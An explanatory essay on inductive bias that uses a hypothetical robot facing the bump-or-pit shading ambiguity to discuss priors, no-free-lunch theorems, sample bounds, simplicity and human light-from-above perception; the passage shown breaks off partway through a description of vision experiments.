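# Why learning systems need assumptions: inductive bias, limited sensors and the rule that light comes from above

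## Why a robot with limited sensors has to assume something

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data. People, animals, computer programs and machines with cameras all work from partial information, which usually fits several states of the world, so something besides the information has to determine which state they act on. Philosophers have discussed this problem since the eighteenth century. Vision scientists face it when they ask how an eye recovers depth from a flat image, and machine learning researchers whenever a program has to generalise from examples.

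A hypothetical robot on an obstacle course has to climb a steep bank scattered with round bumps and round pits. It can climb a bump, but a pit would trap it. Its only sensor is a camera that faces the bank squarely, so the top of the picture is uphill. When a round patch comes into view that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, the robot must either roll on or steer round it. The figures in this example are invented, but the optics are real.

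A bump on a wall looks brighter at the top than at the bottom under a high lamp, because its upper side faces the lamp. A pit in the wall looks the same when the lamp is on the floor, because its upper side tilts downwards and catches the light from below.

### The shading equation

Shape from shading is the task of working out the relief of a surface from the light and dark in a single image. The physicist Ernst Mach wrote down the basic equation in 1866 and, as Kunsberg and Zucker recount in *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (2018), he already recognised that many curved surfaces could produce the same pattern of light. For a matt surface under one distant lamp, Xiong, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2013), in *From Shading to Local Shape*, use a form of the equation that comes to this:

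$$\text{brightness} \;\propto\; \frac{-p\,l_x - q\,l_y + l_z}{\sqrt{1+p^2+q^2}}$$

Here p is the slope of the surface from left to right and q is its slope from bottom to top, both measured as rises towards the camera. The numbers l<sub>x</sub>, l<sub>y</sub> and l<sub>z</sub> give the lamp's direction by how far it lies to the right, towards the top of the picture, and towards the camera. The numerator grows as the surface turns to face the lamp, and the denominator corrects for the steepness of the slope.

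A lamp placed high, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), lights a bump whose sides have a slope of one half. On the upper side, the surface falls away toward the top of the picture, so q is −0.5 and the brightness is (0.3 + 0.8)/1.118, or 0.98. On the lower side, q is +0.5 and the brightness is 0.45. The same calculation gives the brightness for the other combinations.

| Relief | Lamp | Brightness of upper side | Brightness of lower side |
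|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | High | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Pit | Low | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Pit | High | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Bump | Low | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The first two rows match exactly at every point of the patch. A pit is a bump with all its slopes reversed, so p becomes −p and q becomes −q. Moving the lamp to the opposite side reverses the signs of l<sub>x</sub> and l<sub>y</sub> and leaves l<sub>z</sub> unchanged. The two minus signs in each product in the numerator cancel, and the denominator contains only squares, so it stays the same. Vision researchers call this the convex-concave ambiguity. Cast shadows can sometimes resolve it, since a bump casts its shadow on the ground beside it, while the rim of a pit casts one inside the pit. But the equation leaves out cast shadows, and relief as gentle as that in the table produces none.

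The same picture can also fit shapes other than a bump or a pit. Xiong and colleagues studied small patches whose relief follows a quadratic formula. They proved that a noiseless picture generally determines the shape if the observer knows where the light is. If not, four combinations of shape and light generally remain, and when the true shape is an oval bump, two of the four are saddles. Their proof doesn't cover a perfectly round bump, because such a bump curves equally in every direction. In that case, the same algebra allows a continuous range of saddles, each with its own light position.

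Paint adds further possibilities. Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, point out that infinitely many combinations of shape, paint and light reproduce any one image exactly. They borrow an example from the vision scientists Edward Adelson and Alex Pentland, in which any one of several artists in a workshop could produce the required picture alone. One would paint it on a flat canvas, another would bend a surface, and another would project light. The robot's patch could therefore be a flat disc painted to look curved.

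Before considering the lamp's position, the robot's designer has already assumed that the bank is matt and evenly coloured, that the light comes from one distant source, and that every round patch is either a bump or a pit. These assumptions limit the robot's hypothesis space, the set of answers it can consider, to two. The picture can't rule out either one. This is called underdetermination, which means that the available data fit several incompatible hypotheses equally well.

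A better sensor can reduce the robot's need for assumptions, but how much depends on what the sensor measures. Engineers often add a second camera or a probe on a stick, either of which would distinguish a bump from a pit in most cases. *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading* (Oharazawa, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a thermal camera, which films an object as a lamp warms it. The spread of heat depends on how the surface curves, but heat alone is not enough to tell a hollow from a bulge at any given point. Shading is also ambiguous, because one brightness value, even with a known lamp, is consistent with a whole cone of directions in which the surface might face. When the lamp's position is known, the two measurements together resolve these ambiguities at almost every point. When it is unknown, reversing every slope in the scene along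 with the lamp changes neither measurement, a global ambiguity of sign that the paper acknowledges. The robot then needs other information or an assumption to choose between the scene and its reversed version.

A robot that has concluded it is facing a pit may still be unsure whether the pit is a shallow dent or a deep hole. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille showed in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* that a flattened version of an object, under suitably altered lamps, gives images identical to those of the original, including the shadows, and that a small movement of the viewer does not reveal the flattening.

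Another reply is that the robot should not choose at all. Kunsberg and Zucker prefer to describe all the surfaces that fit a patch, then use other cues, such as the object's outline or a highlight on it, to choose between them. This is good practice when such cues exist, because it stops a system from committing itself too early. But the imagined robot has no other cues and cannot wait for any. Steering round the patch is also a decision, and if the robot steers round everything, it may never get up the bank.

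### What the assumption about light is worth

Suppose that one third of the patches on the course are bumps and two thirds are pits, and that the light comes from above 95% of the time for both kinds. Out of 300 patches, 100 are bumps, and 95 of those are bright at the top. The other 200 are pits, and only the 10 lit from below are bright at the top. So 95 of the 105 patches with a bright top are bumps, and the probability that a patch with a bright top is a bump is 95/105, or about 0.90.

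Write a for the probability that the light comes from above. The calculation then becomes

$$P(\text{bump} \mid \text{bright at top}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}a}{\tfrac{1}{3}a + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-a)} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

A robot that assumes nothing about the light's direction would set a to one half. The formula then gives one third, which is the share of bumps on the course, so the picture has added no information. A bright top makes a bump the more likely answer only if a is greater than two thirds.

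The figures of one third and 0.95 are priors. A prior is the probability that a learner gives to a hypothesis before it sees the present data. It also determines whether new data raise or lower the learner's estimates, as Yudkowsky (2007) shows in *Inductive Bias* with an urn of ten red and white balls. Two observers start by giving red a chance of one half, then see three balls drawn, all red. The first knows that the urn began with five of each colour and lowers the chance of another red to 2/7, since two of the remaining seven balls are red. The second thinks that each ball was made red with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and raises the chance of another red to 4/5.

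The robot can treat a bright top as evidence for a bump because of its prior about the lamp. This prior is the light-from-above assumption, the rule that a scene is lit from overhead, and it is the robot's inductive bias. In his textbook *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defines a program's inductive bias as the set of assumptions one must add to the data for the program's answers to follow logically. In the strict version of the robot's rule, the patch is bright at the top, it is either a bump or a pit, and the light comes from above, so it is a bump. This conclusion does not follow without the assumption about the light.

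Barron and Malik built a program that applies the same principle to real photographs. It searches for the most probable combination of shape, paint and light that reproduces the image, using three separate priors: surfaces tend to be smooth, paint tends to be uniform, and illumination tends to look like natural illumination. Because these priors supply information the image lacks, the program needs only a single image. It did better than earlier methods on a standard set of test images.

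Once it is on the bank, the robot can compare the top of the patch with the bottom and roll on if the top is brighter, without calculating any probabilities. A rule like this is a heuristic, a simple rule that usually gives a good enough answer but is sometimes wrong. On the figures above, it classifies 285 of the 300 patches correctly. Psychologists have disagreed about how to judge the heuristics people use. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied the systematic errors that heuristics produce, with Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that heuristics are often well adapted to the settings in which people use them. The robot's rule lends some support to both views, because its accuracy depends on the lighting.

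### The same robot in a hall lit from the floor

The robot now moves to a hall with lamps in the floor, where light comes from below 95% of the time and the mix of bumps and pits is the same. Out of 300 patches, 5 bumps and 190 pits are now bright at the top, so a bright top means a bump with probability 5/195, or about 0.03. The robot still computes 0.90. It classifies 15 of the 300 patches correctly, whereas a robot that ignored its camera and called everything a pit would get 200 right. These counts treat all mistakes as equal, but falling into a pit harms this robot far more than taking a detour.

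The robot's camera still works and its arithmetic is correct; only the hall has changed. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained in and those it is used in. Johnson imagines a biological counterpart, deep-sea creatures for whom light usually comes from below, through cracks in the Earth's mantle. Their visual systems would assume that light comes from below, and that assumption would work well for them.

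Working systems have the same difficulty. Oharazawa and colleagues note that current models trained on large image collections to estimate depth from a single photograph may do so poorly when a scene differs greatly from the training images. They also mention that Barron and Malik's program uses one lighting prior for natural scenes and another for the laboratory. This works as long as someone specifies which kind of scene the program is given.

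The robot can't tell from its pictures alone whether the lamps have moved or the course has more bumps. In the old hall 35% of the patches were bright at the top, and in the new one 65% are. But a course with overhead lamps and twice as many bumps as pits would also give 65%, since 190 of 200 bumps and 5 of 100 pits would be bright at the top. To detect the change in the light, the robot has to assume that the proportion of bumps to pits has stayed the same, so it can check one assumption only by making another. Getting stuck would be more direct evidence, but that is what the robot is trying to avoid.

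### Hume, Quine and three meanings of "bias"

The robot's designer might defend the 95% figure by pointing out that the light has come from above in nearly every hall so far. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. As Antony (2022) explains in *The Importance of Being Partial*, Hume argued that experience cannot teach us that it will, because past experience is evidence about the future only if the future does resemble the past. He concluded that people must have an inborn disposition to reason this way, and that the only defence of doing so is the practical one that things seem to go well when they do.

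The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine generalised the problem in the twentieth century. He observed that infinitely many hypotheses are logically consistent with any finite amount of data. Scientists clearly still arrive at successful theories, so Quine asked how people acquire knowledge rather than whether they have any. His answer, in Antony's account, was that people bring their own assumptions to the evidence. They favour simpler hypotheses, and they generalise using an innate sense of which things resemble each other.

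Hume's and Quine's answers both apply to the robot. It cannot derive the light-from-above assumption from the picture, and it cannot use the picture without some such assumption. The practical defence is only as strong as the assumption's track record, which comes from halls with ceiling lamps. Mitchell brought the argument into computer science in 1980 with a proof that a learner with no bias cannot generalise at all.

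Building on this, Johnson defines a bias as anything that systematically guides a system from inconclusive evidence to a definite answer. It can be a belief, an unconscious habit or a feature of how the system is built. The robot's bias might be a line of code that mentions the lamp, or a comparison of two brightness values written by a programmer who never thought about lamps. The robot would behave the same way in both cases, but someone reading the program could find the assumption only in the first.

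Two other meanings of "bias" cause confusion here. Statistical bias is a systematic direction in a method's errors, whereas inductive bias, as Yudkowsky puts it, is a systematic direction in how a learner revises its beliefs. "Bias" can also mean prejudice, an unfair prejudgement of people, usually because of their group. Whether an inductive bias is fair depends on what it is about and where the learner applies it.

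## What happens to a learner that assumes nothing

Mitchell published his proof in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. The proof concerns programs that learn a rule from examples labelled yes or no, then use it to label new cases. An unbiased program, in Mitchell's sense, selects rules only by their consistency with the examples, so it would consider every possible rule and drop one only when an example contradicted it.

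A learner that assumes nothing cannot classify any case that is not among its examples. For every rule that fits the examples, another rule gives the opposite answer on the new case and the same answer on every other case. This second rule fits the examples just as well, because they don't include the new case. The rules that fit the examples therefore form pairs, with one rule in each pair answering yes and the other no, so a vote among them on a new case always ends in a tie.

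### Eight patches and 256 rules

Suppose an engineer describes each patch on the robot's obstacle course by three yes/no features: whether it is bright at the top, has a soft edge, and is wide. The code 110 stands for a patch that is bright at the top and soft-edged but not wide. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of patch. A rule assigns each kind a yes or no for whether the robot can climb it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The engineer tests five kinds of patch and records the results.

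| Patch | Bright at top | Soft edge | Wide | Can the robot climb it? | Surviving rules that answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | no | 0 of 8 |
| 000 | no | no | no | no | 0 of 8 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | not tried | 4 of 8 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | not tried | 4 of 8 |
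| 001 | no | no | yes | not tried | 4 of 8 |

Each result halves the number of rules, so five results leave 256/32 = 8. These are the eight ways of filling in the three blanks, and for each blank, half of them predict one result and half predict the other. Two more trials would leave two rules, which would predict different results for the last patch. Choosing the trials cleverly doesn't help. Mitchell's lecture slides, *Computational Learning Theory*, compare the task to a game of twenty questions, in which the best possible question halves the number of rules. Getting from 256 rules to one takes eight halvings, and there are only eight patches, so the unbiased program can't learn the rule until it has tried every patch and has nothing left to predict.

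If the program considers only conjunctions, it has 28 rules to choose from instead of 256. A conjunction is a rule that requires, forbids or ignores each of a patch's three features, which gives 3³ = 27 rules, and one more rule answers no to everything.

The patches 111 and 100 are both climbable, although one is soft-edged and wide and the other is neither, so a conjunction that accepts both has to ignore the edge and the width. Two candidates remain, "bright at the top" and "every patch", and the failure on 011 eliminates the second. The remaining rule labels 101 climbable and 010 and 001 not climbable. The program needed only three of the five results to find this rule. The other two, on 110 and 000, could have contradicted it but did not, so they are a small test of the assumption.

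Riddle (1998) makes the same point about Candidate-Elimination, Mitchell's procedure for tracking every rule still consistent with the examples. The procedure could generalise beyond its examples only because of an implicit assumption that the right rule was a conjunction.

That assumption may be false. Suppose the robot can climb patches that are bright at the top unless they are both wide and sharp-edged, in which case they are too steep. This rule fits all five results, but it is not a conjunction, and under it 101 is not climbable. The program sends the robot up the patch anyway. Nothing in its data indicates a mistake, and since only one rule is left, there is no competing answer that might show the case is uncertain.

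The engineer would discover other false assumptions sooner. If the climbable patches were those with an odd number of features, 111 and 100 would be climbable and 110 would not. No conjunction fits those three results, so the program would run out of rules and the engineer would know that the assumption was wrong.

Mitchell thought a bias needed justification, and he listed several kinds that a programmer could justify. One is factual knowledge of the domain, such as that lamps hang from ceilings. Another is the intended use of the rule. If a wrong yes does far more harm than a wrong no, the program should prefer cautious rules. Knowledge about the source of the examples can also help, since a teacher who picks instructive examples conveys more information than a random sample would. He added a preference for simple and general rules, and analogy with rules the program has learned before.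 The first three depend on information about the particular task, but the preference for simplicity does not, and most of the later argument has been about it.

### How many examples a learner needs

In the small example, the price of considering every rule was that the engineer had to try every patch. A standard result in learning theory gives a price for larger problems. Let H be the set of rules that the program considers, |H| their number, ε the error rate that the programmer will tolerate and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The result assumes that the true rule is in H, that the examples are independent random draws, and that the program will face cases from the same source. Then it is enough to have m examples, where

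$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* proves the formula in a few lines. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is no more than e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

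With ten features, an error rate of 0.1 and a risk of 0.05, the formula gives 140 examples for a program that considers only conjunctions, of which there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A set of course notes also titled *Computational Learning Theory* reports the same figure. Ten features produce 1,024 distinct cases and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. For a program that considers all of these rules, the formula gives about 7,130 examples, roughly seven times the number of distinct cases.

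That figure looks absurd because the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum. If all cases are equally common, about 1,650 random draws leave roughly a fifth of them unseen. A program that memorized every case it saw and tossed a coin for the rest would then be wrong about 10% of the time on average, though it would do no better than chance on new cases. The gap between the figures for conjunctions and for all rules widens quickly as the problem grows. Each extra feature adds about 11 examples to the first and doubles the second. With twenty features, the figures are 250 and more than seven million.

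### The no-free-lunch theorem

Restricting the rules to conjunctions helps if the true rule is a conjunction and can hurt if it is not. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) proved that these gains and losses cancel exactly over all possible true rules. This result is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples.

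In its simplest form the theorem concerns a finite set of cases with yes/no labels, and a training set that leaves out at least one case. It counts errors only on the cases left out and treats every error as equally bad. Let F be the set of all possible true rules. Then for every learning algorithm A,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \big(\text{expected error of } A \text{ on unseen cases when } f \text{ is true}\big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

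We can check this with the patches. Eight rules remain after the five results. On the three untried patches, the conjunction program makes no mistakes if one of those rules is true, one mistake under three of them, two under another three, and three under the last. Averaged over the eight rules, it gets one and a half of the three patches wrong. A program that always answered no, or one that always picked the most complicated surviving rule, would have the same counts of mistakes, but under different rules.

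One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between learning methods. The researcher sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the held-out part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the method that predicts worst. The theorem implies that the two procedures do equally well on average across all possible true rules, if each rule counts equally.

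Wolpert notes that the equality fails for some ways of scoring errors, including squared error. When the labels are 0 and 1, a program that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every case, while one that predicts only 0 or 1 averages 0.5 over all possible rules. Hedging therefore has an advantage that requires no assumption about the world, but it doesn't help anyone decide which patches to climb.

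### Is the even average itself an assumption?

The theorem gives every possible rule the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all ways of labelling the unseen cases remain equally likely however many examples the learner has seen, the examples carry no information about those cases. All algorithms therefore do equally well in such a world, but nobody has shown that the actual world is like it.

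Wolpert anticipated the objection, arguing that users have no formal justification for an algorithm unless they can show that the real distribution of problems favours it. He also extended his argument to distributions of problems. Averaged evenly over all possible distributions, the algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same objection applies to this average, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes it. Wolpert later denied, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that he had ever advocated a uniform distribution. He describes it as a tool for proving that an algorithm performs well only to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on. He adds that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't settle which algorithm to use.

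A weaker statement holds despite the objection. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This statement doesn't depend on averaging, since one bad situation per algorithm is enough. In the patch example, the conjunction program fails on the steep-patch rule, while a program built to expect that rule would succeed.

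Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude from this that learning theory justifies many standard methods relative to a set of rules, which the user supplies along with the data. The figure of 140 examples is a guarantee of this kind. It holds if the true rule is a conjunction, and the engineer has to defend that assumption from knowledge of the course. This seems the best reading of the dispute, and it means that one can criticise a learning method for using its assumptions badly without first solving Hume's problem.

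Other researchers think that one general assumption covers most real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the simplicity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs it. Almost all possible data are complex in this sense. At most about one string of bits in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. An even average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

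Real data, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard collections of tables and images, and most shrank well below their original size, even counting the size of the network. They found that learners also favour simple patterns. When they gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula. Versions of GPT-2 with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, already favoured repetitive sequences over irregular ones.

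So a preference for simple answers suits the data that people have collected, and neural networks have this preference before training. Wolpert had replied to earlier arguments of this type that they assume a prior in favour of short programs, which his theorem allows. He is correct, but Goldblum and colleagues weaken the objection by offering evidence that the prior fits. That evidence comes from past data, so relying on it for future data is circular in the way Hume described.

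### "Grue" and the language of description

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty with simplicity in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

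"Green" is simpler than "grue" if we start from "green" and "blue", because the definition of "grue" then needs a date. But suppose that a community grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. These people would need the date to define "green", which they would call "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise".

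The same trick works on the patches. Call a patch "brark" if it is bright at the top, except that a wide, sharp-edged patch is brark if it is dark at the top. None of the five patches the engineer tried is both wide and sharp-edged, so on those five "brark" and "bright at the top" coincide. A program that describes patches by brarkness, edge and width, and considers only conjunctions, will learn the rule that the robot can climb brark patches. It will reject 101 and accept 001, while the original program does the reverse. The two programs have the same data and the same preference for simple rules, and differ only in vocabulary. Defining either word in the other vocabulary takes the same number of steps.

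*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020, preprint) proves a general version. For any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, and any ordering of them, some programming language ranks them by length in that order. No language is simplest in itself, because every language describes its own instructions most briefly. The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that changing the language changes any description's length by at most a fixed amount, so enough data will override the choice. Muhlstein accepts this but points out that the fixed amount can be arbitrarily large, so the defence offers no guarantee for any particular amount of data.

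In practice, researchers do not pick their languages to favour strange hypotheses. Goldblum and colleagues built theirs from addition, multiplication and division before seeing what the models would do. Goodman's solution was similar. He held that people are entitled to generalise with words that have a long record of successful use in past predictions, as "green" does and "grue" does not. This policy is reasonable, but it puts the assumption in the choice of words. An engineer who describes patches by the brightness of their upper edge has already partly decided which hypotheses are simple for the program.

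### Why a false assumption can do better

A false assumption can also help when there is little data, although the false ones so far have hurt. Suppose the engineer wants to know the average bump height in each of two halls. The true averages are 48 and 52 millimetres, and individual bumps vary around them with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The engineer can average the measurements for each hall separately, or make the false assumption that the halls are alike and average all the measurements together. The table gives the expected squared error of each estimate.

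| Bumps measured in each hall | Halls treated separately | Halls assumed alike |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.5 |

With fewer than about 12 bumps per hall, the false assumption gives better estimates. The pooled average centres on 50, which is 2 millimetres off for each hall, and this adds a constant 4 to its mean squared error. The rest of the error comes from random variation in the sample, and pooling halves this part by doubling the number of measurements. Separate averages centre on the right values but vary more from sample to sample.

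The psychologist Tom Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, gives the general formula for problems in which the learner predicts a number:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The noise is the part no learner can predict. Bias here is statistical bias, the gap between the truth and the learner's average answer over many possible samples. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average from sample to sample. Restricting the hypothesis space usually lowers the variance but may raise the bias, which is called the bias-variance trade-off.

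Griffiths illustrated this by fitting curves to noisy points from a quadratic function. He drew 100 samples of ten points and fitted each with a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial. The straight lines resembled each other but were wrong on average, because a line can't follow a curve. The eighth-degree polynomials were close to right on average, but individual ones swung wildly as they bent to pass near every noisy point. The quadratics were close to right on average and also resembled each other. When he repeated this with 100 points per sample, the quadratic and eighth-degree fits had nearly the same small variance.

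Griffiths connects this with an old disagreement about human learning. Researchers who believe children have strong inborn biases for particular subjects, as Noam Chomsky does for language, stress how little data children receive. Those who believe in one general learning mechanism stress how many different things it has to learn. Under the formula, both groups can be right about the conditions they have in mind. Gigerenzer also bases part of his defence of heuristics on the trade-off.

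### Can enough data replace bias?

Variance falls as data accumulate, so a restriction that helped with ten points becomes a hindrance with a thousand. But the learner still needs some preference between rules, because Mitchell's tie holds for every unseen case, however many others the learner has seen, and in most problems nearly all cases remain unseen. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The eighth-degree polynomial did well with Griffiths's 100 points because it is itself a strong assumption: it describes a smooth curve with nine adjustable numbers.

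What large amounts of data do permit is a different kind of bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule hypotheses out, from soft biases, which only rank them. The conjunction program has a restriction bias, or hard bias. Wilson's main example of a soft one is a polynomial of high degree J, whose coefficients w<sub>j</sub> a computer chooses by minimising

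$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_{j=0}^{J}\gamma^{\,j}\,w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The factor γ<sup>j</sup> penalises high powers of x more than low ones. If the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, and the higher terms come into use only when the data can't be fitted well without them. Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a penalised one of the same degree on three problems of differing complexity, with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others in every case. He concludes that the word "trade-off" is misleading, because a flexible model with the right preferences can have both low bias and low variance.

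The sample bound shows why a soft bias can require few extra examples. The term ln|H| gives every rule the same weight. The version that Wilson uses gives each rule h a prior P(h) and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). In the ten-feature example, we can give half of the prior probability to the conjunctions and spread the other half over all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. If a conjunction fits the examples, the same reasoning gives 147 examples instead of 140. The program needs seven more examples, but it can still accept any rule. If the truth is an arbitrary rule, though, the bound is still more than 7,000 examples.

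With the three-feature patches, a soft preference for conjunctions would lead to the same choice as the hard one, and the robot would get stuck on the same steep patch. But once 101 turns out not to be climbable, the hard program has no rules left, while the soft one can recover by moving on to the next rule in its order.

Wilson goes further and calls restriction biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He cites work in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as building the symmetry in, and much better when the data were only roughly symmetrical. Goldblum and colleagues found something comparable when they joined a small image network to a large one, with a penalty that favoured the small one. The combination matched the better of the two networks on both small and large image collections. Wilson co-authored that paper, so it does not independently support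 his view. Sample sizes also leave out computing time. No program can search through 2¹⁰²⁴ rules one by one, and a restriction may be what makes a problem small enough to compute.

Large neural networks have enough adjustable numbers to memorise random labels, yet they generalise. As a network grows, its error on new cases can fall, then rise as it begins to fit noise, then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Wilson attributes the second fall to a stronger bias towards simple functions, not to data replacing bias. On his account, many settings of a large network fit the training data perfectly, and those that amount to simple functions take up a growing share of the space as the network expands, so training is more likely to end in one. He cites findings that larger trained networks compress into smaller files and that larger language models prefer simpler sequences. He also reproduces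 double descent in a linear model, which shows that the pattern is not peculiar to neural networks. He says it is still an open question why larger networks have the stronger preference for simple functions.

A learner could also use data to choose its bias. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the best, then with probability above 99% its error rate on fresh cases would be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on the held-out ones. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, because the guarantee limits only the gap between the two error rates. If labels were random, it would still hold, but both rates would be close to 50%. The calculation assumes that fresh cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it does not cover a distribution shift like the robot's move to the hall with lamps in the floor.

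Recent large language models take this approach furthest. Wilson describes how a model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as programs built for that purpose, without any change to its weights. In his view, such models learn general principles from their training text, including a preference for simple explanations. Data from earlier tasks then serve as a prior for the next one, much like the previously learned rules in Mitchell's analogy. That earlier training also had to start from some preference, which in the experiments with untrained GPT-2 came from the network's design.

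## How human vision uses the assumption that light comes from above

People face the robot's problem whenever they look at a shaded picture. To study how they solve it, psychologists show them grey discs on a plain background. Each disc fades smoothly from light at one edge to dark at the opposite edge, and nothing else in the picture indicates the disc's depth or where the light comes from. Most people see a disc that is light at the top as a bump and one that is light at the bottom as a hollow. When they turn the page upside down, the discs that looked like bumps look like hollows, and vice versa.

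The American scientist David Rittenhouse explained illusions of this kind in 1786. He argued that people expect light to come from above because it usually does, and that they interpret the relief accordingly. Forty years later the Scottish physicist David Brewster described a similar effect with carved gems, in which a raised figure can look like an engraved one. *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases*, by Mazzilli and Schofield, includes a photograph of a hollow lit from below, which people often see as a bump lit from above.

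Other assumptions also affect what people see in the discs. If a disc fades from left to right, the light-from-above assumption favours neither a ball nor a cavity. People usually see a ball lit from the left, though with some effort they can see a cavity lit from the right. An article in Scientific American attributes this to a general preference for convex shapes. It also describes a display with two rows of discs shaded in opposite directions. People who see one row as balls tend to see the other as cavities, as they should if a single lamp lights the whole scene.

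### Finding the odd disc out

Kleffner and Ramachandran (1992), in *On the Perception of Shape from Shading*, timed observers as they searched for one disc among others with the opposite shading. If people have to inspect the discs one by one, the search takes longer as the number of discs grows. When the shading ran from top to bottom, a single bump among hollows seemed to jump out, and observers took no longer to find it when there were more discs. The odd disc did not jump out when the shading ran from left to right, or when each disc changed abruptly from light to dark, although it still differed from its neighbours in brightness. Kleffner and Ramachandran concluded that people extract relief from shading early in vision, before they group the parts of a scene together.

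Practised observers found bumps and hollows equally easily, but novices were much better at finding a hollow among bumps than a bump among hollows. To explain lopsided results like this, Sun (1996), in *Three-Dimensional Shape from Shading*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, proposes that observers mainly detect differences in apparent paint. When people see a pattern as a solid object lit from above, they partly discount its light and dark areas as shading, so it looks evenly painted. A pattern that is harder to see this way still looks painted in contrasting greys, so it stands out.

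Sun tested this by using stereoscopic pictures to make some patterns look solid and others flat. Observers found a flat target among solid patterns more easily than a solid target among flat ones. When she replaced the shaded patterns with wire outlines, the advantage reversed, which is hard to explain if people search by shape alone. Another of her displays shows the effect on surface colour without time pressure. It contains a group of upside-down cubes among upright ones. The darkest face varies across the upside-down cubes, and viewers try to pick the one with the same greys as the upright cubes. The correct answer is the fifth, but people choose the fourth or even the third, both of which are too light. The illusion disappears when they turn the page upside down. So the assumption about light affects both the colour and the relief that people see on a surface, which are two of the unknowns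 that Barron and Malik's program also has to estimate together.

"Above" can mean towards the top of the head or away from the ground, and these directions differ when the head tilts. Kleffner and Ramachandran found that the grouping of discs into bumps and hollows depended mainly on the picture's orientation on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. For a person lying on their right side, a disc that is bright on its right edge therefore looks like a bump, because that edge is towards the top of their head, even when the room is lit from the ceiling.

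Adams (2008) refined this result in *Frames of Reference for the Light-from-above Prior in Visual Search and Shape Judgements*. Observers did two tasks with similar shaded patterns, with their heads fixed upright or tilted by 45 or 60 degrees. In the search task, only the orientation of the pattern relative to the eye mattered. When observers reported which shape they saw, they corrected for about 30% of the head's tilt. At a tilt of 60 degrees, that would move the assumed light about 18 degrees back towards the true vertical. A rule fixed to the eye needs no information from the sense of balance, and it works well as long as people keep their heads roughly upright.

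### Above and to the left

Sun also measured which lighting direction people find easiest to work with. She showed 24 shaded circles for a fraction of a second and then covered them with a second pattern. In half of the trials, one circle had the opposite shading to the rest. The others were shaded as if lit from one of twelve directions, spaced 30 degrees apart. For each direction, a computer adjusted the display time until the observer was right about two thirds of the time, so a shorter display time meant an easier search. Six right-handed and six left-handed people took part.

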